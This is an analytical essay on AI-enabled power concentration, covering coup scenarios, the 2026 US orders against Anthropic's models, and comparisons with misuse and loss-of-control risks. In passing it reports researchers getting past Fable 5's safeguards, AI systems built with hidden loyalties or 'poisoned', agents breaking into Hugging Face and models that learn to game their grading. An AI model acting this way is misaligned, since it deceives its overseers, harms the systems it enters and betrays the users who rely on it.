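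Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading project but still serious with several. The claim that it is still serious with several is convincing for loyal workforces and hidden loyalties, since a corrupt executive needs customers for those more than a technical lead. It is less convincing for exclusive access. An executive at one of four equal firms would face three rivals with the same capabilities, unless using AI to do AI research gave his firm a lead. Publishing model weights can reduce concentration between projects, after the usual capability lag, but it does not stop an executive from keeping the newest model for himself.

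Another objection is that governments have the police and the army, and could send the police to switch off a data centre. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that very good AI doesn't automatically put anyone in charge, and that mature democracies almost never have coups. The state's monopoly of force is a good reason to doubt that a company could seize a country in the next few years, but it doesn't protect against a president or general who already commands that force and no longer needs soldiers to agree. If armies automate, the monopoly would also protect the state less, because anyone who controlled the software would control the weapons. Forethought therefore lists heads of state and military officials alongside the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

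### Slower routes through wealth and information

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes an economic route in which AI becomes cheaper than people for most work, wages then fall, and income goes to the owners of AI systems and other capital. If those owners were few, they could use their wealth to influence governments or bypass them. Governments would also lose a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers would no longer bring in most tax revenue.

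Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 2% from taxes on AI companies. It then has far more to fear from a strike than from an AI company's threat to leave. If automation reverses the two figures, the company gains the leverage that workers used to have, even if elections continue.

The world is a long way from this. No company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours, and the whole industry's disclosed AI sales are around 0.1 per cent. How fast this could change is very uncertain. The 80,000 Hours profile cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human *tasks* by 2047, but gave the same chance of automating all human *occupations* by 2116. Neither date is a good basis for policy, because the two questions sound almost the same but the answers are 69 years apart.

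Legislatures could break this chain by taxing the owners and sharing out the money, and people without jobs would still have votes. The profile replies that very fast change could make elections too infrequent to matter, while lobbying and misinformation distort them. That reply depends on the speed of change, and a legislature that acts while most voters still earn wages has far more leverage than one that waits. Competition also weakens the chain, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. If many firms sell similar models, or customers can run good open ones, prices fall and most of the benefit goes to users instead of owners. Cheap open models therefore matter more here than in the coup scenarios, but they would not restore the value of people's labour, and the owners of chips and data centres could still become very rich.

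The other slow route is interference with what people can know, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference. In its illustrative scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about a proposed merger between the two leading AI companies. The advisers, which run on those companies' models, give persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The public agrees to the change, so nobody has to break the law or replace soldiers.

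This route would work only if most people got their information through a few suppliers and somebody slanted the answers without anyone noticing. Journalists and researchers can expose a crude bias at one company by putting the same question to several models, but they would probably miss a small, consistent bias and would certainly miss one that all the main suppliers shared. This route has less direct evidence than the others. It may matter mainly because it makes the others easier, since people who can't tell that wealth or military power is becoming concentrated are unlikely to organise against it. 80,000 Hours reports that the experts it has consulted disagree about whether power grabs, wealth or information matters most.

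### Dependence on a supplier

Today's AI is already enough to make users dependent on a supplier. A user is dependent when they rely on a model that runs on another party's machines and have no equally good replacement ready. The supplier, or a government acting through it, can end the user's access. Either one gains power over the user when the threat of losing access makes the user change course.

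The capability lag gives a first estimate of how much users would lose if they were cut off from a closed model. At a capability ratio of 2.3, a security team whose closed model succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks would fall back on an open model that succeeds on half of all tasks of about five hours. This estimate is too low for a team that has to rebuild its software around the open model, and too high for one whose tasks all take an hour.

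Suppliers sometimes restrict users on their own initiative. Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, came out in June 2026. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers were protesting against limits Anthropic had placed on it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the way he had lost access for his work "appalling". Competition restrains suppliers to some extent, because those that annoy their customers lose them to rivals, but it doesn't restrain a government that orders a cut-off in this way, because the government has no such customers to lose.

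### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and Mythos 5 has fewer. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

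According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers everyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

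| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations the Commerce Department had approved |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks under way about adding others |

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get past the model's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complied, but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including Moonshot's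 Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But if the result is right, the order removed very little danger, because attackers could do the same things with models they already had.

Security experts were more concerned about defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) lists people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom among the signatories. The signatories argued that no real risk justified the order, and that it had taken the best models away from defenders, who need AI to find and fix flaws before adversaries do.

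The letter is good evidence that professionals wanted these models, but weaker evidence of harm. Fable 5 had been out for three days, and few teams can have come to rely on it in that time. Anthropic also found that weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report, which implies that defenders had substitutes for those tasks too. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Its partners lost what Anthropic calls the most effective model for finding vulnerabilities, and the approved partners waited two weeks to get it back.

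On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, reportedly about 100, from the Mythos licence requirement. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. The government's influence over releases therefore already extended beyond Anthropic.

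Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing. Still, the government had cut off access and the company had made concessions, so every condition in the dependence chain was met.

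The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on this ground, among others. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order took effect within hours and ended before a court ruling could have helped customers much.

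Here a government exercised power over a firm and, through it, over users in every country. Concentration made this easier. One letter to Anthropic was enough because the models ran only through services the company controlled. A similar letter could not have disabled existing copies of an open-weight model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military uses a model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

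On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and a memo two days later gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

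The designation relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In California, Anthropic challenged the use of section 3252, which lets the secretary exclude suppliers to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by an adversary. Lin blocked the government's actions in late March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that the designation did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

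The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation during the case. On Anthropic's side it saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and it weighed this against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

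The two rulings applied different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the judges also differed on how closely to examine a claim of national security. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product and found none. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had called Anthropic hostile emailed the company to say they were "very close" to a new contract. The appeals court's majority deferred much more to the secretary. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quote its view that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority".

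The court record also helps test the hidden-loyalty chain. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, change or switch off a model running on military systems, or even see what users typed into it. The government then argued instead that a future version of Claude might arrive already "poisoned", which is very close to Forethought's scenario of a company selling the military a secretly disloyal system.

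Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new version before approving it. But Forethought expects a hidden loyalty to be hard to find even with rigorous tests. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the appeals judges, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box". If nobody can inspect a model well enough to rule out disloyalty, the same suspicion applies to every supplier, and the secretary excludes companies based on whether he trusts them. A company could lose his trust by refusing his terms, even if it had no plans for sabotage.

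### Firms over states, or states over firms?

A company's refusal to sell gives it a veto over military decisions only if the military cannot buy from another company. Hegseth described the dispute as Anthropic trying to seize such a veto, and he had a point, because its unelected executives wanted to decide for the whole US military that Claude would not run lethal autonomous weapons. But he also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

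Competition therefore strengthened the government. Having several AI firms is usually meant to stop any one of them from dictating terms to a government or the public. In this case it also meant that no single firm could keep the military from a use the firm considered dangerous. Forethought proposes, among other safeguards, that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts. Such a rule is weak if the government can switch to a capable supplier that doesn't insist on it, so either every capable supplier must insist on it or the law must require it.

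A sole supplier would not necessarily have been in a stronger position, since Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to provide Claude. The government's continued interest in Anthropic's models is a better argument for corporate power. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency was already deploying it. A firm with a capability that others lack can evidently survive a dispute with its own government. Even so, Anthropic gave evidence that the government's measures, if reinstated, would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

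The two cases mostly show the state's power over firms. Officials cut off a product worldwide in one evening, and threatened a company's business because it would not change a contract. Judge Lin, customers who sued and experts who protested acted as checks on the officials, while the number of AI companies hardly mattered as a check. Neither case disproves the coup scenarios, which depend on much more capable AI and automated armies. But both are a reason to worry at least as much about officials who can command a frontier AI company as about the executives who run one.

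On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. If the ruling stands, other AI developers will have good reason to accept "all lawful uses" without arguing.

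## Comparing concentration with the other large risks

Delangue's claim that concentration is the main risk holds only if misuse, loss of control and authoritarian states are smaller risks. It isn't enough that a few executives or officials could use AI to take power. People who rank these dangers often mean different things by "main", so an adviser can easily mistake a difference in definitions for a disagreement about facts.

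### Four meanings of "main"

A risk can be the main one because it is the most likely, because its harm would be the greatest or the hardest to reverse, or because too few people are working on it. The table compares four risks over ten years, using invented numbers. Harm is on a scale where a severe power grab by executives or officials counts as 100.

| Risk | Chance | Harm if it happens | Chance × harm | Chance the harm is permanent | Yearly spending on prevention |
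|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe power grab | 2.0% | 100 | 2.0 | 50% | $20 million |
| Catastrophic misuse | 1.0% | 150 | 1.5 | 10% | $2 billion |
| Loss of control | 0.5% | 500 | 2.5 | 90% | $500 million |
| Authoritarian state entrenches itself | 20% | 8 | 1.6 | 40% | $1 billion |

With these numbers, authoritarian entrenchment is the most likely, loss of control is the most severe and the hardest to reverse, and a power grab is the most neglected. Multiplying chance by harm puts loss of control first. But loss of control has never happened, and someone who put its chance at 0.3 per cent instead of 0.5 would give it a score of 1.5 and rank the power grab first.

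The ranking also depends on how the risks are grouped, because a risk can rank higher if it is defined broadly and the others are split up. An authoritarian state that entrenches itself has concentrated political power too. If we add that row to the power grab, concentration scores 3.6, well ahead of the other risks. If we count only power grabs by company executives, which is closest to the claim about a few firms, it scores less than 2.0.

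The right meaning of "main risk" depends on the decision. A legislature choosing whether to act now or wait should care most about whether a harm can be reversed, since it can correct other mistakes later. A foundation with a million dollars to give should care about how neglected a risk is, but only where the money would help. Some risks are neglected because nobody knows what to do about them.

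### Balance of power as a safety measure

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg mostly treats concentration as a cause of the other risks, without ranking it against them. He discusses job losses, cyberattacks, biological weapons, government tyranny, foreign rivals and loss of control, and for each he wants a balance of power in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another. The headline of Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) calls one entity with too much control his "biggest risk". He comes closest to this when he says that the most dangerous scenario for keeping control of AI would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

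He argues from two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, defenders would make every system more secure.

The courtroom is a favourable example because a lawsuit has two sides, a judge and an agreed way of ending. A biological attack has none of these, and a victim's AI is little help if the hospital has no treatment. Zuckerberg is more cautious about this risk, though he notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a major problem. He wants governments to control the physical materials and approve new treatments faster, and says the strategy should change if harmful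 examples begin to emerge. Waiting for examples is sensible when the harms are small, but a policy on attacks that could kill millions needs to prevent the first one.

To keep AI itself under control, he relies on many agents that each serve a different person or business and check one another. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* had already criticised this kind of argument. Mowshowitz argues that humans keep some balance of power because each of us can be in only one place, has limited abilities, has to work with unreliable allies, and eventually dies. AI agents may be copies of the same model, able to coordinate almost perfectly, and whoever has more hardware can run more of them.

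Zuckerberg also describes a case in which the balance would fail. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. It would then match the rest of the world combined with only about 1 per cent of the world's compute. Zuckerberg proposes that companies devote the significant majority of their compute to people's own goals. But if only the self-improving system had the hundredfold gain, a 90 per cent majority of the compute would provide only about 8 per cent of the intelligence. His plan therefore works only if the improvements spread quickly to everyone else or several labs make them at the same time. He mentions the second possibility but doubts that anyone could count on such systems being benevolent.

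His other argument is that people will not adopt personal agents they cannot trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. This doesn't follow, because an agent can be reliable at booking flights and still behave badly when it has a difficult goal and few restrictions. OpenAI's models were already in wide use when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, quoted by Chan and Ortutay, responded to the essay by asking why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter" when models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies.

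### Which small group to fear

Dario Amodei also worries about concentrated power, but he ranks authoritarian governments above AI companies as a risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He fears what an authoritarian government could do with it, above all China's, which he considers the most likely to overtake the United States. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and that AI companies are "the next tier of risk". The companies have data centres, expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, whom they could manipulate.

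Amodei and Zuckerberg agree that a small group with overwhelming AI would be dangerous, but they differ on whether that group is more likely to be a foreign government or a rival company. Amodei ranks China first and companies second. Admitting that companies rank second goes against his own interest, but putting China first does not, because it supports export controls and a strong American industry. Mowshowitz objects that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. The US government's orders against Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence for including democracies on the list, though a court and a change of government can restrain American officials in ways that have no equivalent in China.

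Amodei's essay doesn't rank the risks by probability, and he warns that nothing in it is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". Among the ways that individuals might misuse AI, he worries most about biological attacks, because they could do enormous damage and are difficult to defend against. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks that across millions of people and several years there is a serious risk of one that kills millions.

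By June, Amodei wanted more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he proposed that governments block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety tests, as they do with aircraft. In September he told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

Sam Altman fears that proposals like these could produce the concentration they are meant to prevent. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be decentralised among people, and that the second is much better. The first of OpenAI's five principles is to resist the consolidation of power, partly by making key decisions through democratic processes and not just within AI labs. In August he said that some people are so nervous about AI escaping human control that they want to "trade off a lot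 of liberty for safety", as quoted in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). Wheatley takes this as a veiled reference to Amodei.

The point about how risks interact is a good one, but Altman accepts the same trade in smaller amounts. In the April principles he wrote that OpenAI could imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, he said AI development might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, and that OpenAI had paused its own model training. He and Amodei therefore disagree about how much liberty to give up, when, and who decides. Altman has not given a threshold for any of these, which makes his position hard to test.

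### Losing control to AI itself

A third group puts loss of control first. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, loss of control is the main risk by likelihood, severity and permanence, and which company owns the model matters much less.

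Many employees of the leading labs share at least part of this concern. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They said competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but did not ask it to slow anything yet. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

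Mowshowitz reproduces the letter's text and some early signature counts in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It had 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab (1.9 per cent). Together, these signatories made up about 4 per cent of 26,259 employees, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg wrote that slowing American releases by even a month could add significant risk to America's lead.

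We can't infer from these figures what AI workers in general believe. The other 96 per cent may have agreed without signing, or never seen the letter, and many of them don't work on models. The letter was also deliberately broad, so people could sign it without endorsing any particular view of the dangers, as Mowshowitz points out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's escaped agents or machines replacing humanity. The signatories did not compare loss of control with concentration.

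Any survey that ranks AI risks has a similar problem. If a pollster asks "Which AI risk worries you most?", one respondent may name the most likely risk and another the most severe. If 60 per cent pick misuse and 40 per cent pick loss of control, everyone may still agree that misuse is more likely and loss of control more severe. In a useful survey, pollsters would define each risk, give a time period, and ask separately how likely it is and how bad it would be.

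Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90. This is his own summary, and he is firmly in the pessimistic camp, but it shows that an average would mean little. Almost no other risk could be the main one if the chance is 90 per cent, but at 2 per cent the other risks still matter and an adviser has to compare them.

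In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws also told the leading labs to work together, writing that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Such coordination would give a few companies a shared say over how fast everyone else gets new technology. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, acknowledged that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust issues.

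### Institutions that can absorb the shock

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the other camps pay too much attention to the models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard AI as transformative, but think institutions will slow its effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes a related argument and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

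Kapoor and colleagues argue that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics mistakenly assume that superintelligence would overcome every human obstacle. People who believe this focus on who builds the model or how to slow its development. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favour defences that would work no matter who has one. They call societal resilience "the most neglected component" of current defences.

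This claim is about a neglected remedy and doesn't show that any one risk is the largest. But it matters for the comparison because resilience reduces the damage from several risks. Hospitals that can handle a new pathogen limit the harm whether it was released by terrorists, by accident or by a rogue AI. Independent courts make a coup harder for a president or a chief executive.

Their view holds only if AI doesn't remove the obstacles they rely on. As evidence, they cite their own tests of open-ended research, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. METR, however, found that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Both can be true, since an AI that can't write a good paper by itself can still save researchers a lot of time. But the speed-up would be enough to tighten the race between companies, even if hospitals and courts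 changed slowly.

### Bostrom's trade-off

Openness may reduce concentration but increase the risk of losing control of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made this argument in 2017 in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He expected the near-term effects to be good, because more people could use the technology at little cost, but he focused on what would happen as AI approached or exceeded human abilities.

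Bostrom distinguishes the *control problem* of designing AI to do what its designers intend from the *political problem* of ensuring that the people and institutions that gain power from AI use it for the common good. Solving one doesn't solve the other, since a tyrant could use a perfectly obedient AI, and a well-meaning democracy could build an AI it can't control.

Openness helps with the political problem by making developers more equal. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, and it is harder for one of them to monopolise the benefits. But the same equality worsens the control problem in two ways:

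- **The leader can't afford to pause.** Suppose some safety work can only begin once the system is finished, and takes six months. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and still be ahead. A developer with a one-month lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it.
- **The leader can't afford a slower system.** If a safe AI runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can choose the safe one and stay in front.

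Having more competitors also raises the chance that at least one of them is reckless. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead without safeguards. With four developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. With twenty, it is 88 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real developers influence each other, but the chance is still very likely to rise with the number of developers.

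Bostrom argues that openness could sometimes concentrate power. If compute is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms gives more influence to whoever can buy the most chips, typically governments and large companies. If the bottleneck is one last clever idea, openness gives a small group everything else it needs, which could make it more likely that such a group takes control.

Bostrom also considers the hope that many AIs would keep each other in check, which is now central to Zuckerberg's case. He points out that having many competing humans did little to help the other human-like species that once lived alongside them. Openness may also lead developers to build on the same code, so that their AIs share the same flaws. And a world with many independent powers may be unable to agree, which would be disastrous if a cheap technology let any one of them cause enormous destruction. Bostrom therefore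 sees value in a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body that can settle major global problems. A singleton could be democratic, so one can want more central coordination and still want to prevent a small group from seizing the future.

On the other side, openness lets outsiders work on safety. They may be less prone to wishful thinking than the people building the system, and more interested in the public good than in its performance. Bostrom gives real weight to this, but notes that much of the benefit doesn't require publishing technical details. His conclusions differ according to what a developer shares:

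| What the developer shares | Expected effect | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Wider use now, a tighter race later | Good in the near term, dangerous near the most advanced AI |
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | More people can improve and use safeguards | Good, if little other sensitive information leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but rivals may speed up | Mixed |
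| Goals, plans and governance | More trust and outside supervision | Generally good |

The bottom three rows are mostly transparency. Bostrom's argument therefore supports the transparency half of Delangue's remedy much more than the openness half.

A developer could try to get the benefits of both open and closed development by starting open and closing later, which is roughly what OpenAI did. But Bostrom pointed out that a policy of openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can abandon it at the critical moment.

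Bostrom's ethical assumptions also affect the result. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today has a reason to want AI sooner, because around 1 per cent of the population was dying each year and advanced AI might save many of them. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should care more about avoiding a permanent catastrophe, even if that means delay. Bostrom thinks openness has only a modest effect on speed, so he gives most weight to its effect on the race.

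Nine years later, the race is already tight without much openness. About four American companies have models of similar ability, so a leader that paused for six months would probably lose its lead to another closed developer first. Open-weight models, which were 93 days behind on 3 December, would overtake it next. Publishing one more set of weights would therefore reduce a leader's ability to pause by less than Bostrom feared. It also shares less than the openness he analysed, which covered source code and algorithms. But it could still do harm by making an agreement harder to reach, because it is easier to get four firms under one government to negotiate than twenty in several countries.

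### A break-even test

An adviser can turn this trade-off into a rough calculation. Suppose that publishing a model cuts the chance of a severe power grab from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. These numbers are invented too. The model's release lowers expected harm if

0.2 × harm of a power grab > 0.1 × harm of misuse.

Dividing both sides by 0.1 shows that release comes out ahead unless misuse would be more than twice as bad as a power grab. In general:

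break-even ratio = cut in the chance of a power grab ÷ rise in the chance of misuse

If misuse is 1.5 times as bad as concentration, with harms of 150 and 100 respectively, publication lowers expected harm from 3.5 to 3.45. If misuse is three times as bad, publication raises expected harm from 5.0 to 5.1. Someone can think concentration is the larger risk and still oppose publication, or think misuse is the larger risk and still support it. The decision depends on how much publication changes each risk, which can't be worked out from their ranking alone.

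The break-even ratio is less precise than it looks. If the starting figures are exact but the 1.8 and 1.1 are rounded to the nearest tenth, the true cut lies between 0.15 and 0.25 points and the true rise between 0.05 and 0.15, so the ratio could be anything from 1 to 5. Nobody can estimate the chance of a coup to a tenth of a percentage point, so the test is better for identifying what two people disagree about than for settling their disagreement.

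The figures without release should also account for other developers publishing similar models anyway. If a comparable model will be available in two months, release changes both chances by much less. The answer can also depend on how we measure harm. An attack that kills 10 million people is worse than a coup that kills 100,000 if we count only deaths over the following year, but perhaps not if we also count the loss of elections for a century after the coup.

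Leaving out a risk can reverse the result, even if release changes that risk only slightly. Bostrom's argument implies that release might also raise the chance of losing control, say from 0.50 to 0.52 per cent. With a harm of 500, as in the first table, that adds 0.1 to expected harm. In the case where misuse is 1.5 times as bad as a power grab, release had reduced expected harm by 0.05. With the risk of losing control included, release increases expected harm by 0.05.

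### When one disaster leads to another

The test above is misleading if the adviser estimates each risk as though the others stayed the same. Expected harms can be added up even when the risks aren't independent, but the probabilities have to account for how one event can cause another.

A government might respond to an attack by taking emergency powers over AI and then keep them. Suppose the estimates of 2.0 and 1.8 per cent exclude this route to a power grab, and 30 per cent of misuse catastrophes would lead to one. If we ignore the small overlap, the chance of a power grab becomes 2.30 per cent without release and 2.13 per cent with it. Release then reduces the chance by 0.17 percentage points instead of 0.2, and the break-even ratio falls from 2 to 1.7.

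Smaller attacks could matter more because they are more common. Suppose release raises the chance of a serious but limited attack from 10 to 12 per cent, and one in ten such attacks leads to a power grab through emergency measures. That adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a power grab, which cancels the benefit in the original example. This is a version of Altman's worry that fear could centralise control. One in ten is probably far too high for a healthy democracy, but the June order against Anthropic shows how quickly officials can act on a fairly minor security finding.

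Two disasters together may also do more harm than they would separately. A government that has just lost its independent officials in a coup will probably handle a pandemic badly. If misuse catastrophes and power grabs were independent, the chance of both would be about 0.02 per cent with or without release, so an adviser could ignore it. If 30 per cent of misuse catastrophes led to a power grab, the chance of both would be at least 0.30 per cent without release and 0.33 per cent with it.

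Some interactions between the risks favour openness. The companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" (quoted by Willison). One flaw, or one stolen model, could affect hospitals, banks and government offices at once. Secrecy inside a leading company also makes it easier for an executive to misuse a model and harder for staff to notice signs that they are losing control of it. Reducing concentration could therefore also reduce the risks of misuse and loss of control, which is the best argument for calling concentration the main risk.

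The speed of progress affects all of these risks together. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that progress is slow and a 20 per cent chance that it is fast. If it is slow, release cuts the chance of a power grab by 0.25 points and raises misuse by 0.05 points. If it is fast, the leader gets so far ahead that release doesn't reduce the chance of a power grab at all, but it raises misuse by 0.3 points. The averages are the same 0.2 and 0.1 as in the original example, with a break-even ratio of 2, but the ratio is 5 if progress is slow and zero if it is fast. An adviser who used the average would recommend the same policy in both cases, when it would be better to publish while progress is slow and stop if it speeds up. That only works if somebody outside the companies can tell that progress is speeding up before the next set of weights is public.

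## Estimating what publishing model weights changes

The benefit of a release, like its marginal risk, depends on what people could already do without it, so it is often smaller than people would expect from the announcement. Suppose that on 3 December an American developer had published the weights of a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government agency that refuses to run Chinese models would have been 93 days behind the frontier instead of 177, and the leader's advantage in task length would have fallen from a factor of 3.1 to 1.8. A start-up already running Kimi would have gained little beyond a second supplier.

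An average over all users would hide both results, so it is more useful to consider each gain separately and ask who can use it and for how long.

### What a downloader gains

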